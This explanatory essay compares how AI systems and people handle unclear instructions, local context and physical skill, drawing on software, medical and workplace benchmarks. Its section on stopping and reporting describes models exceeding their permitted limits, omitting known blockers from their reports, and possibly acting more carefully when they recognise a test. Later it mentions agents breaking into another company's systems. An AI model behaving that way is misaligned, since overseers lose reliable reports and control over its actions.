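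This assumes the answer removes all doubt. If a 10% chance of error remains, asking the question saves only 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, which is still more time than it takes.

The result also depends on whose time a wrong guess wastes. An AI may be able to redo the table in a minute, so a wrong guess mainly wastes the time the manager spends reading the wrong table and explaining the mistake. If that takes 10 minutes, guessing wastes 3 minutes on average, which is less than the 5 minutes a question takes, so the AI should guess or produce both tables. A human assistant may therefore be right to ask more often than an AI, without being any better at handling ambiguity, because the assistant's work takes longer to redo.

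The rule favours asking even when a mistake is unlikely, if it would be hard to undo or if nobody would notice it until the table had reached the board. For example, if a misreading would destroy records that take 100 hours to rebuild, a 1% chance of misreading means an average loss of one hour.

To apply the rule at all, the AI has to notice that the instructions have a second reading.

### Software problems with the details removed

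*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice vague instructions by making the SWE-bench Verified problems vague again. The language model GPT-4o shortened each description, keeping its technical terms but dropping much of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Six models then worked on the problems with the full description, with the short version alone, and with the short version plus a simulated user who could answer questions. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, answered only from the full description and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information.

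The models rarely asked questions unless instructed to, so the researchers required them to ask in the main comparison. All six models then solved significantly more problems than with the short version alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full descriptions, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

In a separate test of whether models could tell vague descriptions from complete ones, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84%. None of the other four did notably well, and rewording the prompt helped only a little. This suggests that the best models in the study can usually tell when a question is needed, even when they don't ask it, so a firm can partly correct the problem by telling them to ask. The weaker models often couldn't tell.

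Asking helps only if the question is good. Some models asked which files to change, though they could have found this out by searching the code. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes got the answer and then searched for the files anyway. It solved 52% of the problems where it had obtained file locations and 55% of those where it had not. The model chose when to ask, so harder problems may account for some of the difference. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of information most increase success on software tasks and which questions users can answer, then uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

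The gains from asking may be larger than these figures suggest. Margondai and colleagues report that models given a problem's description find the faulty file far more often in the software projects that SWE-bench uses than in others, a sign that they have memorised some of the material. A model that remembers the solution can do without the missing details, so it gains less from asking. But the figures may also overstate the gains, because GPT-4o's short versions left out more technical detail than real users' vague descriptions do, and real users are less patient than a simulated one.

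The study had no human comparison group, but it defined a vague problem as one missing information that an expert would need to solve it. A human programmer who didn't ask would therefore be stuck too, so any human lead on these tasks has to come from asking more often or asking better questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers do ask when they lack information, but they didn't measure how often.

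### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often work out what they want during a conversation, so the details reach the AI gradually. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one school mathematics problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. The answer is five hours, because he gains 12 an hour. In the split version, the melting comes last, so a model that answers before receiving that detail will get three hours.

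The researchers did this with instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, and ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Average performance was 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Performance dropped even in conversations of only two turns. The scoring was fairly generous, because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer and it lost no credit for earlier wrong attempts.

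Laban and colleagues traced the drop to models offering full solutions too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and relying on their earlier answers after new information had contradicted them. Across repeated attempts at the same instruction, the models' best results fell only slightly, but the gap between their best and worst results grew. This suggests an easy remedy, which is to start a new conversation and put everything the user now knows into one message, but the user must first notice that the conversation has gone wrong.

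The researchers expected real conversations to go worse, because the simulated user always stayed on topic and eventually supplied enough information. But they also gave the models no hint that more details were coming. The strongest models in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025, so the 25-point drop describes that generation. No humans played the assistant, so although people also get attached to their first answers, the experiment doesn't show how much worse a human assistant would do with instructions given the same way.

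### Stopping and reporting in 2026

Newer tests examine what an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, does when it can't complete the task as given. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results on hard or impossible tasks that could lead a model to go beyond what it was allowed to touch. The Michael Dukakis Institute describes stopping to ask for help as the better course in this test. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is one company's test of its own models, but the change is large and took only a few months. Developers can evidently train a model not to press on regardless, at least in the situations they test.

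A related problem in the next release was that its two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out when reporting on their work, though they did about as well on most tests of whether they behave as intended. Mowshowitz (2026) relays this overall finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's safety report of 17 November, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on such omissions, which it calls "blocker deception". OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle and states that added instructions in its coding agent, Codex, make the omissions much rarer.

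An agent can do more harm by failing to report an obstacle than by failing to ask a question. Suppose it can't find the complaints file for one region, so it estimates the number of complaints without telling the manager. The manager might have accepted the estimate, or might have known where the file was, but now has no reason to look. Under the rule, a wrong guess now counts as more harmful because the mistake will be found later, if at all.

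Tests may also overstate how carefully models ask and report in ordinary work, because a model may take more care when it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

Users' impressions of GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with the system card. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in late November that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's opinion, based on his own view and mostly negative feedback from others. Yet the same model scored 100% on games where the player has to discover the goal without instructions. One likely reason for the difference is that a game confirms a correct guess by letting the player move on to the next level, while a manager's request provides no such signal. The manager also may not have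 decided every detail when making the request.

None of these 2026 tests appears to include people doing the same tasks, so they can't establish a human lead. People also misread instructions, and people wrote the vague software descriptions. Members of the public failed most of their attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Some employees guess instead of asking because they don't want to look ignorant or bother a busy manager, pressures an AI doesn't face. A fair comparison would give programmers the shortened software problems and the same simulated user, then count the questions they ask and the problems they solve. Until someone runs it, a human lead on unclear instructions is plausible but unmeasured. A colleague who has worked with the manager for years may well guess better, but that would reflect knowledge of the organisation rather than a general skill with ambiguity.

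### How far should a new fact shift a diagnosis?

Human scores are available for comparison when the evidence is ambiguous. Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess reasoning in cases where even experts may disagree. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and then adds a new fact. The test taker marks on a five-point scale whether the new fact makes the proposal much less likely (−2), much more likely (+2), or something in between, with 0 meaning no change. For the patient with the cough, the proposal might be pneumonia and the new fact might be that the patient has no fever.

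A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, since there is no single correct answer. The usual scoring method gives an answer credit according to how many of them chose it. Suppose six of ten panel members mark −1 for the missing fever, three mark 0 and one marks −2. An answer of −1 earns full credit, 0 earns half (3 ÷ 6), and −2 earns a sixth.

Scores on script concordance tests rise with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) tested 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6 out of 100, doctors in specialist training 71.2 and specialists 76.7. In *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil*, Roberti, Roberti and colleagues (2016) found averages at one medical school of 51.6% among students who had not begun clinical training and 63.4% among those who had.

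PCMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes a set of 750 such questions that McCoy and others published in 2025 for testing language models, drawn from ten collections across several countries and specialties. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often did worse than senior residents, doctors near the end of their specialist training, and that the researchers blamed overconfidence. On this kind of test, overconfidence means changing a rating too much. A model that marks −2 for the missing fever is right about the direction but loses most of the credit.

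The preprint about the question set, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also reports that OpenAI's o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although o1-preview, unlike GPT-4o, reasons at length before answering and did better on other medical tests. Perhaps training on problems with one right answer made o1-preview more likely to commit to a single answer, which helps on ordinary exams but hurts on these questions. That would fit the explanation for why models don't ask questions, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

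These results support the view that humans were better than AI at weighing new clinical facts in 2025, but the models tested are now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with the models of late 2026. Because AI caught up so quickly on the ARC tests, hospitals shouldn't base decisions on these results without a new test.

### Scoring against experts who disagree

Even a new result would need careful interpretation, because the score measures agreement with a panel, not whether the answer was right. In the fever example, a doctor whose opinions vary just as the panel's do would score about 77% on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17), so specialists can lose marks just because they disagree with each other. A model that always picked the panel's most common answer would score 100%, higher than most of the panel's members, without having any more information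 about the patient. A low score can come from poor judgement or from a sound opinion that few panel members shared.

The same problem occurs outside medicine. Margondai and colleagues describe GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared AI and human output on these tasks without knowing which was which, and they agreed with one another only to a limited extent. When judges differ this much about what good work looks like, a small lead for either side is weak evidence that its work is better.

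Expert panels are also expensive to assemble, and educators have started looking for substitutes. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, researchers had ChatGPT-4o write a 32-question script concordance test and used six language models instead of experts to set the scoring key. Such a test may be useful for student practice, but it can't help compare AI with doctors, because doctors would lose marks for disagreeing with the models.

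### The first hour of a case

Ambiguity in medicine is usually greatest at the start of a case, before the test results arrive. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, scored AI models on clinical reasoning. Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest, with 78% overall, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, with 64%. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete but struggled at the open-ended start of a case. Most did better when they also received laboratory results and images.

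Another study compared OpenAI's o1 with senior hospital doctors on real, unedited patient records and found that the model did better overall. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* reports that the model's lead was largest at initial triage, when the least information was available. By hospital admission, the lead had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

The doctors' results largely resolve the disagreement. Both models and doctors do worse with less information, and in the second study the doctors were further behind when information was scarce. A fall in an AI's score as cases become less clear is therefore not evidence that people handle unclear cases better. The same caution applies to the 25-point drop that Laban and colleagues found. o1's lead is also compatible with the script concordance results, because picking the most likely cause from limited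 information is a different skill from judging how far one more fact should shift an opinion. In the 2025 measurements, AI did better at the first skill and experienced doctors did better at the second.

If a hospital leaves the judgement to its doctors and has AI only summarise the notes they read, the summary can still remove the ambiguity before a doctor sees it. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked 9,184 expressions of uncertainty in 1,200 clinical documents on a five-level scale. When three language models processed the documents, they often preserved the original wording of the uncertainty less than half the time, and they had trouble telling neighbouring levels apart. Doctors who summarise a colleague's notes presumably make some of the same changes, so this result doesn't show that doctors do better. The lost uncertainty still matters for the patient with the shadow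 on the X-ray, because a doctor who reads "pneumonia" where a colleague wrote "possible pneumonia" has less reason to order the scan that would find a tumour.

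## Judgement that depends on context

An instruction that is unclear to a newcomer can be clear to someone who has worked in the office for ten years and knows which customers complain out of habit, which tables the board reads and what the manager meant last time. People usually mean this kind of knowledge when they argue that AI lacks context and that a person should therefore decide.

The argument that humans have an advantage in judgement that depends on context conflates three things: knowing local facts, having a sense of what counts as good work in a particular place, and setting goals. Suppose a small software firm has to decide on a Friday afternoon whether to release an update. One employee remembers that an important customer is showing the product to investors on Saturday, which nobody has written down. The lead programmer thinks the update works but falls short of the firm's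 standard. The owner decides whether speed matters more than never embarrassing a customer. Better records, memory and access would help an AI with all three, but to very different degrees.

### What better records would hand over

Local facts are the easiest to give to an AI. If the demonstration were in a calendar that the AI could read, it would have the same information as the employee. But nobody writes down everything that might matter later, and people deliberately keep some facts out of the records, such as a plan to drop a supplier. Letting an AI read everything is also a security risk. The human advantage here depends on what a firm records and lets the AI read, so two firms with the same model can get different results.

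Standards are harder, because the lead programmer may not be able to say what is wrong with the update. This is Polanyi's paradox again, but it is less of an obstacle to a model that learns from examples. If the firm has kept thousands of proposed changes and the programmer's verdict on each, a model can learn to predict those verdicts. A firm that has kept only the finished code has much less to train a model on, because the rejected changes are missing.

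When the question is about goals, records only help the AI predict what the owner will choose. If she changes her mind, that makes the prediction wrong, not her choice. She could let the AI choose, but this would give it authority without showing that it has more skill. People often misjudge their own interests, and an AI might predict what the owner would want on reflection better than she can in the moment. That would be a good reason for her to take its advice, but the decision would still be hers because the firm and its risks are hers.

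### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a related distinction between two things every decision needs, prediction and judgement. They define prediction as using the information you have to fill in information you lack, and judgement as working out how much each possible outcome matters.

Suppose that releasing the update today is worth $1,000 to the firm and that a failure would cost it $10,000. If the AI predicts a 5% chance of failure, the expected loss is $500, so the firm should release. With the demonstration on Saturday, a failure would cost $50,000. The AI's prediction is still 5%, but the expected loss is now $2,500, so the firm should wait. The firm should release only when the chance of failure is below the benefit divided by the loss, which is 10% on an ordinary Friday and 2% on this one.

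Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect judgement to become more valuable as machines make prediction cheaper, much as Autor argued for tasks that computers cannot do. They also allow that a machine can learn to predict a person's judgement after observing enough of that person's choices. Much of what firms call judgement then becomes prediction. Anyone who knew about the demonstration could have worked out that it made failure more serious. The programmer's standard is a fact about what the programmer will accept. The judgement that remains is how much delay the owner will accept to spare a customer embarrassment.

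Tests of AI rarely separate these parts. But some tests supply the context with the task and others leave the AI to find it, and scores differ a great deal between the two kinds.

### Developers in code they knew well

The best-known experiment on context comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

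Becker, Rush and colleagues saw the developers' knowledge as one likely cause of the slowdown, which was greater on tasks the developers knew well. Some developers also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. A developer who already knows which file to change gains little from a tool that has to search for it, and loses time correcting its mistakes.

METR (2025) also ran an AI agent on a small set of tasks from the trial. The agent's code passed the project's automated tests in 38% of 18 attempts, but none of it was ready to merge into the project's official code because it lacked tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's usual quality. Automated tests check whether code works, but the maintainers who decide what to merge also consider whether they want to maintain it for years.

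These results are dated, because the developers mostly used models from early 2025. The slowdown estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and reported the new data in February (METR, 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the follow-up alone doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR still thought a real speed-up was likely and that its estimates were probably too low.

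The main reason was selection. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, AI would halve the time on three of them and make no difference to the rest, and the developer holds back those three. The experiment then measures no gain, although AI would have saved 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off other developers. Hours had also become hard to count, since a developer with several agents running can work on something else while waiting.

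A trial that compares work with and without AI needs people willing to work without it. By early 2026 such people were hard to find, so there may never be a clean modern repeat of the 19% result.

### How long a task can be

METR's other well-known measure avoids this problem by having the AI work alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

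| Model and release date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about a working week |

Recent time-horizon estimates are rough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was this wide because the model could do nearly every task in METR's set. METR (2026) found that the results had become more sensitive to the method of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake in March lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

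METR published a new set with much longer tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The working-week figure comes from that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a timed task.

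### What 80% reliability costs

An agent that fails half the time needs someone to check everything it does, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, so shortening a task by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. A fivefold cut in length raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, or the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, so each further fivefold cut multiplies the odds by four. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8 hours, and would succeed 94% of the time (16:1) on tasks of 1.6 hours and 98% (64:1) on tasks of 19 minutes.

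These numbers depend on the 2025 ratio still holding and on the curve being accurate far from the middle, where METR has too few tasks to check. They are also based only on task length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks GPT-5 could do reliably could automate them fully without waiting for a better model.

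### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR designs its tasks to need little context. The instructions are complete, a program can check the result, and the people METR times are new to the code. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. A colleague who already knows the work might need far less. When METR tried its method on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, work that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider between two and eight.

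The 2025 paper rated tasks for "messiness" to see what the clean design leaves out. A task gets one point for each of 16 properties that are common in real work and rare in tests, such as mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change during the task, or unstated criteria for judging the result. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point went with a success rate about 8% lower. Models improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness seems to have delayed progress rather than stopped it, at least within the range METR tested.

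The November 2026 update added a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, the models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the proposals. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

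According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Doing well requires knowledge of what METR has already tried and what its researchers find convincing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat what earned a reward, has less usable feedback when success takes months to show or people disagree about it. This is a reason to expect slower progress than in programming, though going from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year isn't slow. It would help to know how many proposals from human researchers the same staff would have used.

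### Tests that supply the context

GDPval tests AI on work tasks from 44 occupations and supplies the context for each one. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks as complete requests, with any accompanying files. Margondai and colleagues report that when OpenAI published the test in 2025, judges rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 83% for that model. Ties count in the model's favour, and the judges often disagreed, but an increase that large is unlikely to be noise. When someone has already gathered the context and written it down, AI now does at least as well as an experienced professional on most of these tasks.

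GDPval leaves out the work of gathering the context. Margondai and colleagues point out that claims that the models are faster and cheaper count only the time and money needed to run them. Someone still has to specify the task, check the result and fit it into the rest of the work. An employee who knows the firm may take nearly as long to specify the task as to do it.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, instead tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, including architectural plans, animated videos and small games. The projects took freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025.

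That score is weaker evidence about context than it appears, because the brief supplied most of the context. Many of the failures were more basic, such as damaged files, missing parts and poor drawing. The human baseline is also generous. It is 100% by design, because the set includes only projects that a freelancer completed, not those that freelancers abandoned or clients refused. The agents are more than a year old, so the 2.5% score shouldn't guide a decision in December 2026.

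### Would the maintainer merge it?

A more direct test of local standards is to ask the people who hold them. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting some human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Passing the tests did not reliably mean that a change was ready to merge, though the models dated from 2024 and 2025.

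In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark built around the same question. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Competent programmers who are new to the same projects would certainly score less than 100%, but without their actual score, it's unclear how far below them the model is.

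Open-source maintainers' standards are unusually easy for a machine to learn because their projects publish style rules, tests and past discussions, including arguments over rejected changes. A model that still gets only half its changes accepted by these projects will probably do worse in a firm that settles such arguments in unrecorded conversations.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of general capability. Epoch chose both the tasks and the standard, so another employer might be easier to satisfy. But any employer who hires for a job also chooses both, and these were among the best models available in late 2026.

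TheAgentCompany, an older test involving local facts, gives agents 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, where they sometimes have to get information from colleagues. Margondai and colleagues report that the best agents completed about 30% of the tasks unaided. Those agents are several generations old, and newer ones would very likely do better.

### AI research inside OpenAI

The most detailed recent evidence about context comes from OpenAI's use of AI in its own work. Its researchers give agents real tasks in the company's code and systems, and OpenAI estimates how often the agents finish without help. The latest figures are from *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026.

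| Task | Earlier success rate without human help | Latest success rate without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that serves models | | 25% (August to October) |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the rise in success rates from March to October isn't a pure measure of ability. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, success rates would rise even with the same model. If they instead began assigning harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report in the series, found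 that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which makes the second explanation more likely.

The success rates also exclude tasks that an agent finished with help. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed 75% of the complex coding tasks, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. In the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

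OpenAI reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on those in METR's original set, which are easier and checkable. The same contrast helps explain the gap between 79% and 25%. An agent that monitors a training run compares logged measurements, such as the error rate, with those from a normal run and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. It usually becomes clear before long whether the alarm was right. Code that serves models has to answer users' requests quickly on OpenAI's particular machines and work with other systems, and some faults may appear only under heavy traffic.

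*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier research and found that work AI can do or speed up tends to have three properties. People can break it into explicit steps, direct the AI through separate sub-tasks, and check the output against rules or tests. Monitoring fits this description well. But engineers can also test serving code and measure its speed, so checking is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two. Serving code may be harder, or depend more on things only the engineers who built the system know.

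### A working week or a few minutes

OpenAI's figures suggest much shorter time horizons than METR's. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, their 50% horizon there is only two or three hours, while METR's new tasks suggest about 40 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability, using data from OpenAI and Google. Faisal gives Naam's results as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI (about 9 hours) and 41 times as long for Google (about 6 hours).

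Naam concludes that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. This is a fair warning to anyone planning to replace staff based on METR's chart, but the two sets of hours may not be comparable. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time an experienced employee would need, and newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, that difference could account for much of the gap at 50% reliability, though not all of the larger gap at 80%. OpenAI also counts any intervention as a failure, even a short answer to a reasonable question.

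On this reading, the horizon is long for work that anyone could pick up and short for work that insiders do quickly because they know the organisation. The human advantage would then lie in knowledge that the AI might still acquire. At OpenAI, it has already acquired some. The September report describes agents as very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Several teams held office hours for researchers with such problems, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of questions in one of the main internal support channels also fell. The answers were presumably already in code, logs and old messages, but finding them had required an experienced colleague.

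Agents still need people to get the best out of them, and the researchers value the combination highly. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. Median use in October was $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday.

### Who chooses what to work on

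Very little of this activity involved choosing goals. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, whose categories run from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating results. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

The share is a poor measure of importance because OpenAI counted text, so a one-sentence decision to abandon a project counts for far less than the project's code. It also doesn't show whether the agents would plan badly or whether researchers don't ask them to plan. METR's evaluation-design task suggests that the agents' research ideas were still weaker than those of good researchers in November 2026, but that was one task with few judges.

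According to OpenAI, people still set the direction of its research and choose which ideas to pursue. They also decide whether to expand a system, pause work on it or release it. Judging which idea will work is largely prediction, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. If it succeeds, people will lose much of their lead in choosing promising experiments.

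In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls. A better model could have estimated the chance of another break-in or the cost of the delay. But how much delay to accept for a given reduction in that chance depends on what OpenAI owes to people outside the company, and no one can determine that from its records.

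## Physical and multi-sensory work

OpenAI's agents do their research work entirely on computers. Plumbers, nurses, cooks and cleaners handle things that bend, slip and spill, so automating their work requires a robot body as well as a model. A robot may be a worse choice than a person because its model picks the wrong movement, its hand can't make the right one, or the whole machine costs more than the person's time. Most published figures about robots don't separate these causes, although each needs a different remedy.

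### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, estimating that natural selection has worked on sight and movement for up to a billion years and on abstract thought for perhaps 100,000. The older skills are therefore highly refined, and people use them without noticing how. He argued that abstract reasoning feels difficult only because it is new to people.

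If Moravec was right, skills that evolved earlier should generally be harder for machines. Nobody seems to have tested this properly. A test would need a list of skills chosen in advance, an evolutionary age for each, and a measure of how hard engineers found them. The usual evidence is a handful of striking examples, and there are counterexamples. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, yet by 2011 computers could beat people at it under certain conditions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and cannot predict which will turn out to be hard. Few people write about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so this selection of examples could by itself produce much of the pattern.

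*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, attributes the difficulty to missing data instead. The web is full of worked mathematics, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and nobody can put it into words, a physical example of Polanyi's paradox. Evolution may well explain why the data are missing, but the two explanations predict different rates of progress. If the difficulty comes from a billion years of evolutionary refinement, machines should catch up slowly, but if it comes from a lack of data, they could catch up quickly in any skill that someone pays to record.

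### Fastening a button

A person buttoning a shirt finds the button and the hole by sight, but their fingers soon cover both. They then rely on touch and on proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are. Receptors in the muscles detect how far each muscle is stretched, and receptors in the tendons detect how hard it pulls, so the person knows how far apart their thumb and finger are without looking.

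The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, according to research Brooks cites in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. Some respond to gentle pressure, which lets a person feel where the edge of the button is. Others detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, and still others detect the skin stretching as the button drags sideways.

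The thumb and finger have to press hard enough for friction to hold the button. Suppose the cloth resists with 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple, and the coefficient of friction between skin and button is 0.5. If each fingertip presses with N newtons, together they can hold against 2 × 0.5 × N = N newtons, so each has to press with at least 1 newton. If grease halves the coefficient, each has to press with at least 2 newtons.

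People don't know the coefficient of friction in advance, so they guess from how an object looks, press slightly harder than they need to, and correct the grip if the object moves. In the 1980s, Roland Johansson and Gunnar Westling found that when an object begins to slip, a person's grip tightens after about 70 milliseconds, too soon for a deliberate decision. Finally, the person feels whether the button has come through the hole, and either lets go or tries again.

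Brooks describes two videos from Johansson's laboratory of a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it. In the first, she takes seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still see and can still feel the rest of her hand. She had no chance to practise in that state, so the videos show the effect of suddenly losing touch, not that the task is impossible without it. A reader pointed out that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking.

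### Combining sight and touch

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested how people combine sight and touch. They asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both, and added visual noise to make the picture less reliable. As the noise increased, people relied more on touch, by close to the amount that a simple statistical rule prescribes.

The rule uses the variance of each sense, which is the square of its typical error. The variance of the combined estimate is the product of the two variances divided by their sum. Suppose a person can locate a buttonhole to within 2 mm by sight and 3 mm by touch. The variances are 4 and 9, so the combined variance is 36 ÷ 13, or about 2.8. The combined error is the square root of that, about 1.7 mm. Each sense gets a weight in proportion to the inverse of its variance, here 9/13 for sight and 4/13 for touch.

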